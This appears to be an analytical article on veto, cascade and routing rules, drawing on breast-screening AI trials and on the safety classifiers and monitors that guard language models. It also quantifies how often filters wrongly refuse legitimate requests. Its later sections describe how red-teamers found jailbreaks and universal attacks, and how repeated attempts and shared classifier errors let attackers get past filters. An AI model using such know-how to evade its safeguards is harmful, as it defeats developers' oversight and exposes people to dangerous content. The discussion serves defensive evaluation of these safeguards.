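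A warning is also more useful if it appears mainly when something is wrong. Quesma measured how often chat models' answers included a request for more evidence, such as a photograph of the underside. GPT-6 Astra's answers included one in 100% of the cases where its first guess was wrong but also in 88% of those where it was right, so users could learn little from the request about whether to trust the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's requests were more informative, appearing in 81% of the wrong cases and 32% of the right ones, but 19% of its wrong guesses came without one. Quesma considers Gemini's figure more worrying, which is reasonable if users follow every request. If they ignore requests that appear almost every time, Astra's advantage could disappear.

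When a system blocks the verdict "edible", it can tell the user that it can't confirm the mushroom is safe and ask for a photograph of the base of the stem. This message is accurate even if the mushroom turns out to be harmless, so it may damage the user's trust less than a false claim that the mushroom is poisonous.

Having an expert check the warnings removes many false alarms but adds some misses. Suppose the expert misses 5% of dangers and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless inputs, and that these errors are independent of the classifiers'. If the expert checks all 1,595 inputs that the full veto stops, false alarms fall from 1,398 to about 280, and 40% of the remaining warnings are real. Misses rise from 2.6 to about 12.4 because the expert wrongly clears nearly 10 dangers. The total cost falls only slightly, from 1,653 to about 1,522, before counting the expert's time. The check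 is therefore hard to justify by this reduction alone, but it could be worthwhile if users would otherwise start ignoring the warnings.

Fatigue also matters more when someone can dismiss the warning. If the system blocks an input automatically, the veto works even when the operator isn't paying attention, although frequent false alarms may lead the operator to raise the threshold or switch the veto off. If the warning only prompts a second look, as it did for radiologists in the German breast-screening study PRAIM, the benefit depends on how often that look corrects a wrong decision.

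## What have trials in breast screening shown?

Breast screening trials apply these rules to real patients. Radiologists and an AI model classify the same mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and a rule combines their verdicts to determine whether the clinic recalls the woman for further tests or tells her that the images look normal. A woman whose cancer is missed is wrongly reassured, usually until her next screening one to three years later.

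Misses are hard to count because doctors don't investigate women whose images look normal. Trials report the detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened) and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), which includes false alarms. Some trials also follow the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers are the closest measure of false reassurance, but an imperfect one, because some were visible on the earlier images while others grew later.

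A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful misses. Screening also finds ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have become invasive, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Double reading as a combination rule

Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues describe the German procedure in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

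The first stage is a hard veto, since either of two radiologists can send a case to a conference, which then removes false alarms. Among 201,079 women whose radiologists worked without AI, 21,996 cases went to a conference, 7,727 women were recalled and 1,202 had cancer. The conferences dismissed nearly two thirds of these cases. Without them, the programme would have recalled about 11% of women instead of 4%, but some of the dismissed cases may have been cancers.

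Other countries settle disagreements differently. At the British centre in the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*), a third reader decides when the first two disagree. This is a majority vote of three in which the third reader votes only if needed.

According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with double reading. Both radiologists examine the same images, and dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from both, so they miss some of the same cancers.

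### PRAIM: an alarm after a "normal" reading

The PRAIM study added AI to double reading at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It covered 463,094 women, of whom 461,818 entered the final analysis. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, has two functions, each with its own models:

- The "normal" tag marks the examinations that look least suspicious to the software, about 60% of the total. Radiologists can see the tag in their list of cases before they open the images.
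- The alarm, which Vara calls the safety net, covers the most suspicious 1.5%. It stays hidden while the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist judges them normal, the software displays a warning, marks the suspicious region and asks for a second look. The radiologist can then accept or reject the warning.

The remaining examinations get neither. The alarm resembles the thresholded veto of the previous section, except that a person can override it. Because it appears only after a "normal" verdict, it can't lead a radiologist to skip the first reading.

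An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's software. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

More than half of the extra detections were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the interval around that increase includes zero. PRAIM therefore supports the claim that AI finds more cancers more strongly than the claim that it prevents dangerous misses.

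### How often did radiologists override the alarm?

The published counts make it possible to follow the alarm through the 260,739 examinations in the AI group:

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alarm | 3,959 | – |
| Radiologist judged the images normal and saw the alarm | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alarm | 1,077 | 48% |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
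| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

In the cases lost at the first step, the radiologist had already found the images suspicious or was not using the software. After that, people could dismiss an alarm at two points. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alarms they saw. They accepted another 536 that did not lead to a recall, presumably because the consensus conference dismissed them.

About 38% of the recalls prompted by the remaining alarms found a cancer, compared with 16% of all recalls in the group without AI. These 204 cancers made up 12% of those found in the AI group, and 142 of them were invasive.

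Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,692 alarms that people overrode were cancers. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, overriding them all would be justified under the cost rule for vetoes only if fewer than about 17 were cancers. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the limit would be about 80. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the overridden alarms after two to three years of follow-up. They say that overriding them may have prevented unnecessary recalls or may have missed chances to detect cancer early.

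They also write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only where the other reader had also judged the images normal. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one reader used the software, and a warning from the other reader would have led to a conference anyway. The published counts don't separate these cases, so 204 is an upper limit on the number of cancers found only because of the alarm.

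### Cancers behind the "normal" tag

A wrong "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, because it may reassure the radiologist. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them. These women benefited because people read the images despite the tag. Eisemann and colleagues show one such case, an invasive tumour that both readers recognised as suspicious although they were using the software.

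The software also scored the control group's examinations, which radiologists read without AI support. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 that it classed as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, but they found 20. The tag may therefore have led them to overlook some cancers, particularly since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alarm.

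But the evidence for this is weak. A difference of 16 cancers is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the groups were not randomly assigned. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with tagged examinations (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest careless reading. Neither count includes cancers that everyone overlooked.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

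PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's software, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program.

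This habit placed more of the suspicious examinations in the control group, which would make the AI appear to detect fewer cancers than it did. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that using the software for 61.7% of one kind of examination and 66.8% of another could create a 13.6% difference in detection even if the AI had no effect.

They discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis. The new method gave most weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. This changed the results considerably:

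| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers also tested their method on an imaginary treatment that could have no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That small difference is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

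Vara's involvement is another reason for caution. The company funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three authors were employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part as customers. However, the team published the anonymised data and its analysis code, so independent researchers can check the adjustment.

### MASAI: one reader or two

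The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of choice by assigning women to the two groups at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked for 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, the procedure was:

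1. The program Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated the scale to place about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but their instructions were to do so only at the end.
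4. A special flag identified roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, as in the control group.

This is a form of routing in which the router chooses how many people read the images, rather than which expert reads them. The readers also see the score. Hernström and colleagues intended it to influence them, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

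Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10. The AI group required 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2% after allowing for the slightly different group sizes. Radiologists nevertheless detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. The AI group had 83 more recalls but only 7 more false alarms.

Radiologists often overrode the special flag, despite their instructions. They recalled only 38.9% (about 255) of the 655 women who had it. This rate isn't directly comparable with PRAIM's, because the PRAIM alarm appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images normal, while the Swedish flag also covered images that a radiologist would have found suspicious without it. Hernström and colleagues conclude that overriding helped to keep false alarms low, which is plausible, but their figures don't show whether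 it also dismissed cancers.

Contrary to the general pattern, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). The difference could easily be due to chance. These tumours can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to appear between screenings.

### Did fewer cancers appear between screenings?

MASAI's main purpose was to compare interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported these results:

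| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The trial was a noninferiority study, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The AI procedure passed because the upper end of the interval, 18%, was below the 20% margin. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that claim.

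The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The sensitivities match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\% \qquad \frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

Most of the improvement thus comes from finding 76 more cancers at screening, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The difference of 65 could include dangerous misses that AI prevented, meaning cancers that would otherwise have appeared after two years. It could also include cancers that would never have caused trouble, and some chance variation.

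The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 centimetres or growing into nearby tissue (38 compared with 48). Screening with AI support found 53 more invasive cancers but did not find more low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless. A large increase in unnecessary diagnoses therefore seems unlikely, although longer follow-up would be needed to rule it out.

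The system nearly halved the number of readings without a clear increase in interval cancers, which is already a substantial result. This result applies to one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a Swedish programme with mostly experienced radiologists.

### When no person reads the low-risk images

In MASAI, at least one human read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues had calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that Vara's software tagged as normal. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers detected among those examinations, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

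A prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, tested this kind of routing. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that the trial included 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Every examination went through both ordinary double reading and a procedure using AI. In the AI procedure, examinations that Transpara classed as low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

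This paired design compares the two procedures on the same women, so differences between groups can't explain the result. The AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. The recall rate also rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%.

The increase in recalls is a drawback. For each additional cancer it detected, the AI procedure recalled about seven more women, six of whom didn't have cancer. Allegretto describes the recall rate as noninferior, which is doubtful for an increase of this size. The increase would have failed the test in PRAIM, which required the whole 95% interval to stay below an increase of 10%.

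Results also depended on the type of image, even with the same model and routing rule. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, neither changed significantly, but the number of readings still fell by 65.5%.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the AI's developer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI procedure missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The difference of 43 is larger than the roughly 30 extra cancers implied by the detection rates, so the two comparisons probably count cancers differently. Of the 11 cancers the AI procedure missed, 91% had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were subtle.

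Even if all 11 were among the roughly 19,900 unread examinations, that would be one known miss in about 1,800. The true number could be higher, because the comparison doesn't include cancers that both procedures missed. Following the women for longer would reveal some of these, but the paired design can't give each procedure its own interval cancer rate, because if either procedure leads to a recall and a diagnosis, nobody can observe what would have happened to that woman under the other one.

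ScreenPoint Medical also states that regulators have not cleared Transpara to rule out cancer without a human reader. Its approved use is to help a doctor who is reading the images.

### A second review in the United States

American clinics usually have one radiologist read each examination, so an alarm can add a second opinion. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied a system with such an alarm at 109 sites in four states. Their study, ASSURE, first appeared online in November 2025.

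The AI helped at two points. It first showed the radiologist one of four levels of suspicion for the examination and drew boxes around suspicious areas. If the radiologist then decided against a recall but the AI's score was above a threshold, the examination went to a breast imaging specialist. A specialist who agreed with the AI discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision. An alarm therefore led to a recall only if both of them agreed with it.

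About 8% of the examinations received this second review. The researchers compared 208,891 examinations after the system's introduction with 370,692 from before. Detection rose by 21.6%, from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Detection increased by similar proportions in Black, Hispanic and white women, and in women with and without dense breasts.

When a study compares two periods, other changes between them could explain a difference in results. Louis and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same radiologists and sites, and the improvement remained after they adjusted for age, race, breast density and reader. However, their follow-up was too short to report interval cancers or sensitivity, so they couldn't measure how many cancers the system still missed. All the authors were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, which makes the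 software, and the data are not public.

The researchers suggest that the second review gives nearly the full benefit of double reading for less than 10% of the added effort. Their results don't establish this, because the first radiologist also had AI support and may have found some or even most of the extra cancers before any second review.

### Which part of each system made the difference?

The studies combined people and AI in different ways, and their ordinary recall rates ranged from 2% in Sweden to more than 10% in the United States. Their results are therefore easier to compare as changes within each study:

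| Study | Human readers with AI | Basis of comparison | Cancers per 1,000 | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two | Radiologists' choice, adjusted | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| MASAI | One, or two at highest risk | Random assignment | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% |
| Córdoba | None at low risk, otherwise two | Same women under both | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |
| ASSURE | One, plus a review of 8% | Before and after | 4.6 → 5.6 | 10.6% → 11.1% |

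Routing reduced the number of readings in MASAI and Córdoba because it determined how many people read each examination. It is much less likely to explain the extra cancers detected. An unread image can't contribute a detection, so in Córdoba the whole increase must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. That support must also have made up for any cancers missed among the unread images. Part of the difference in detections may be due to variation between separate readings of the same images.

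The same reasoning applies less strictly to MASAI. Removing a second reader would normally reduce detection or leave it unchanged, so the increase probably came from the scores, the marks or the special flag. The trial can't separate their effects because the same radiologists had access to all three. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system or came to trust it more.

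PRAIM provides the clearest evidence for an alarm, because the software recorded the radiologist's verdict before and after each one. The 204 cancers that followed accepted alarms amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted increase of 1.0. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first comes from a raw count and the second from weighted data. The second reader would also have caught some of the 204 without the alarm. The "normal" tag may also have helped by leaving radiologists more time for suspicious images. In ASSURE, Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the second review.

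There is less evidence on AI support without routing or an alarm. Hernström and colleagues describe an earlier Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. This suggests showing radiologists the AI's findings can increase detection, but the comparison group came from an earlier period.

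ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, instead treated the AI as an independent reader that could send a case to the consensus discussion. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The gain in detection was much smaller than in MASAI, perhaps because radiologists benefit from seeing the AI's output while they read, but the two studies also used different software.

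GEMINI's design isolates the effect of the alarm better than PRAIM's. The two or three ordinary readers could not see the AI's output. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI had flagged her case, senior radiologists then reviewed it, so any cancer found at that stage was one that the ordinary procedure had missed. Isolating the effect of routing would require a randomised trial with a similar precaution, in which the AI's score determined who read the images but was hidden from the readers.

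## How are these rules used in filters that guard AI models?

For companies that run large language models, as in breast screening, dangerous cases are rare and checking every case thoroughly is expensive. Many of these companies use safety classifiers, which are separate components that score the user's request, the model's answer or both for signs of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or stops the answer partway through.

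A miss is harmful content that reaches the user, such as practical help with a biological weapon. A false alarm is the refusal of a legitimate request, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. The user who receives harmful help usually knows what they asked for, so a miss mostly gives false reassurance to the developer, whose records list the exchange as harmless.

### Two filters in a row

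Since nearly all traffic is harmless, developers often use a cascade, in which a cheap filter screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Suppose the first filter catches 90% of dangerous content and the second catches 95% of what it receives. Out of 1,000 dangerous exchanges, the first lets 100 through and the second lets through 45 of the remaining 900. The system therefore misses 14.5% and catches

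$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$$

which is worse than either filter. Either stage can clear an exchange on its own, so the cascade works like a veto in favour of "harmless".

Developers accept this because the cascade also removes false alarms and saves computation. The table assumes that the first filter flags 10% of harmless content, the second flags 1%, and their errors are independent. The fourth row uses a more cautious first filter, which catches 99% of dangerous content but flags 30% of harmless content.

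| Arrangement | Dangerous content missed | Harmless content refused | Traffic the second filter processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 10% | 10% | – |
| Second filter alone | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| Cascade | 14.5% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Cascade with a cautious first filter | 6% | 0.3% | about 30% |
| Either filter can refuse | 0.5% | 10.9% | about 90% |

Even with a perfect second filter, the ordinary cascade would miss 10%. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold, since its false alarms only trigger a second check.

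When two filters miss the same content, a cascade's miss rate falls and a veto's rises. If the first filter misses everything the second would miss, the cascade's miss rate falls from 14.5% to 10%. Under a veto, where either filter can refuse, the same overlap raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 5%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In Anthropic's first published design, one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. Either could block an exchange, so each had a hard veto. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

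*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the request, while the model is still writing. To reduce computation, it then put a smaller classifier in front as the first stage of a cascade. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

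The team paid people to attack each system with eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
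| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system combines escalation with aggregation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier. The system then averaged the two log-odds scores:

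$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a danger score of 0.95 and, after escalation, the classifier gives it 0.05. The combined score is 0.57 because the probe's score still counts, whereas a cascade that let the classifier decide alone would use 0.05.

The probe and the classifier also complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This fits the earlier evidence that members with different information are more useful than members that differ only in size. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the best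 pair.

The reduction in compute is large and convincing, but not all of it comes from the cascade. Updating the main classifier alone cut its compute to about a third. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original design, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the false alarm rates.

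The evidence for better protection is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities and because the test questions and payments changed during the project. If the final system were no better than the first, the testers would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

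OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade for biological content. A fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, checks whether the content falls into a dangerous category and blocks it if necessary. The cascade covers user messages, calls to external tools and final answers, so it has several chances to catch a dangerous conversation.

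OpenAI reports each stage's recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and its precision, the share of flagged content that really belongs in the category:

| Stage | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Any biological content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose to accept the low precision to catch more dangerous content, even though this blocks some safe uses. These tests don't measure how many ordinary requests the whole monitor refuses or how much computation it needs.

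Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the pair's combined recall. The topic filter's test covered biology in general, and dangerous biology may be easier or harder to recognise. The reasoning monitor's test used deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed.

The guarded model also refuses dangerous requests itself. Without the monitor, it responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to break it. If the monitor independently caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of the prompts would still get an unsafe response. But the prompts the model mishandles may also be unusually hard for the monitor to catch, so the true figure could be much higher.

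### Routing sensitive conversations

ChatGPT has also used routing for safety, to give a better answer instead of refusing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a router chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. The router learns partly from how often users switch models and which answers they prefer. These signals may be poor guides to safety, because someone in distress may prefer an answer that agrees with them.

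OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides separately for each message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI later said that it would send sensitive parts of conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead (quoted in TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*).

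Many more false alarms are acceptable when a filter reroutes messages than when it refuses them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would reroute 450 sensitive ones and nearly 10,000 ordinary ones. Refusing all of them would be unacceptable, but most people whose ordinary messages are rerouted still get a useful answer. False alarms still caused some problems, since Turley was responding to strong complaints from users.

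When a router misses a conversation it should have redirected, the model the user selected still answers, so the harm depends on how much worse that model is than the one the router would have used. In OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. If a router sent 90% of such conversations to the updated version and left the rest with the previous one, about 89.6% of responses would meet the standards. If it sent only half, 84% would.

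OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. That figure measures the improved model, so it isn't evidence that the router recognises distress well. OpenAI didn't publish the router's recall.

A router that judges messages one at a time can also miss a danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a newer safeguard, in which a model writes short notes about warning signs for use in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how many dangerous conversations the system still handled badly.

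### When someone chooses the input

Someone who wants harmful help from a language model can try again after a refusal and reuse whatever works, whereas tumours and death caps don't change in response to the classifiers that detect them. A classifier's average miss rate doesn't predict how often such a person will succeed, because it describes inputs that weren't chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

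Repeated attempts make it much more likely that at least one will get past a filter. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter may stop every variation of one idea but miss every variation of another. A test set could easily contain no example of the second idea, so a filter that catches all 300 dangerous cases in a test may still miss 1% or more of the attempts made by someone searching for weaknesses.

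Better tests therefore measure how much effort it takes to find a failure. Anthropic counted vulnerabilities per attempt and recorded the hours people needed to find them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts by an attacker that adapts to its answers. This test is much stricter than averaging the attempts, but OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that guard the released model, so it doesn't measure the whole system.

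Results also depend on who does the testing. No one in Anthropic's paid programme found a single method that defeated the two-stage cascade on all eight questions at close to full detail. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful questions in a subject, using substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was given information by OpenAI that ordinary users don't have, and found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports fixing all seven.

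Errors that the classifiers share matter more when an attacker is looking for them. With independent errors, the full veto in the invented example missed 1.3% of dangers. That rate is low if dangers arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one of the missed dangers and can then reuse it. Adding another classifier makes the search harder only if it catches dangers that the others miss, which a similar language model may not do.

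Different safeguards can also depend on the same component. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, the group warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still judged the system more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

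Limiting the number of attempts can compensate for some of these weaknesses. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the user banned instead, the probability of succeeding before a ban is about 0.01/0.11, or 9%. With unlimited attempts, it would approach 100%. OpenAI uses automated checks and human reviewers to find and ban such users. This protection depends on preventing banned users from returning with new accounts, and it does little if one success is enough to cause serious harm.

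### A minority veto among language-model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, which approve or reject another model's output. A panel of judges can vote, but a majority vote is a poor safeguard if most judges approve almost everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead tested letting a minority of the judges veto an output, in *Beyond Consensus*.

One study used 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each of 14 language models wrote feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Approving invalid feedback is the same kind of error as missing dangerous content, though invalid feedback isn't dangerous in the way that weapons advice is.

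| Judge or rule | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback approved |
|---|---|---|
| Most single judges | under 25% | over 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 83.8% |
| Majority vote | 19.2% | – |
| Four "invalid" votes override approval | 30.9% | 95.5% |

The minority veto, which needed four votes from a panel of 14, caught about 140 of the roughly 450 invalid items, compared with 87 for the majority vote. It still approved more than two thirds of the invalid items and rejected about 250 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have caught about 100 more invalid items than the veto but rejected about 650 more valid ones. If a miss were more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, Gemini alone would be better than the veto.

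Jain and colleagues chose four votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The four-vote rule had the lowest maximum error, 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after they repaired missing data. But misses and false alarms partly cancel in such an estimate. Across all the labelled feedback, the veto would put the valid share at about 93.5%, close to the true 92.4%, even though it approved most of the invalid items. A safety filter has to judge each item correctly, so an accurate estimate of the overall share is little help.

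Requiring fewer votes to reject feedback would catch more invalid items, but even a single-judge veto could catch at most about 74%, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%. If each judge missed 80% of invalid items independently, all 14 would miss the same item only about 4% of the time. The judges unanimously approved only 58% of the valid items, so a single-judge veto could also reject up to 42% of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes, from a separate test of language-model juries, that the number of judges matters less than how much their errors depend on one another.

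Missing votes need different treatment in a safety system. About 9.7% of the judgements were initially unusable, often because a judge hadn't followed the required format. The minority veto worked well despite this because it counted only explicit "invalid" votes. In a safety filter, however, a judge that crashed could then never block anything, and if enough judges failed, the system would approve everything. It would be safer to run a failed judge again, or to withhold approval until enough judges have answered.
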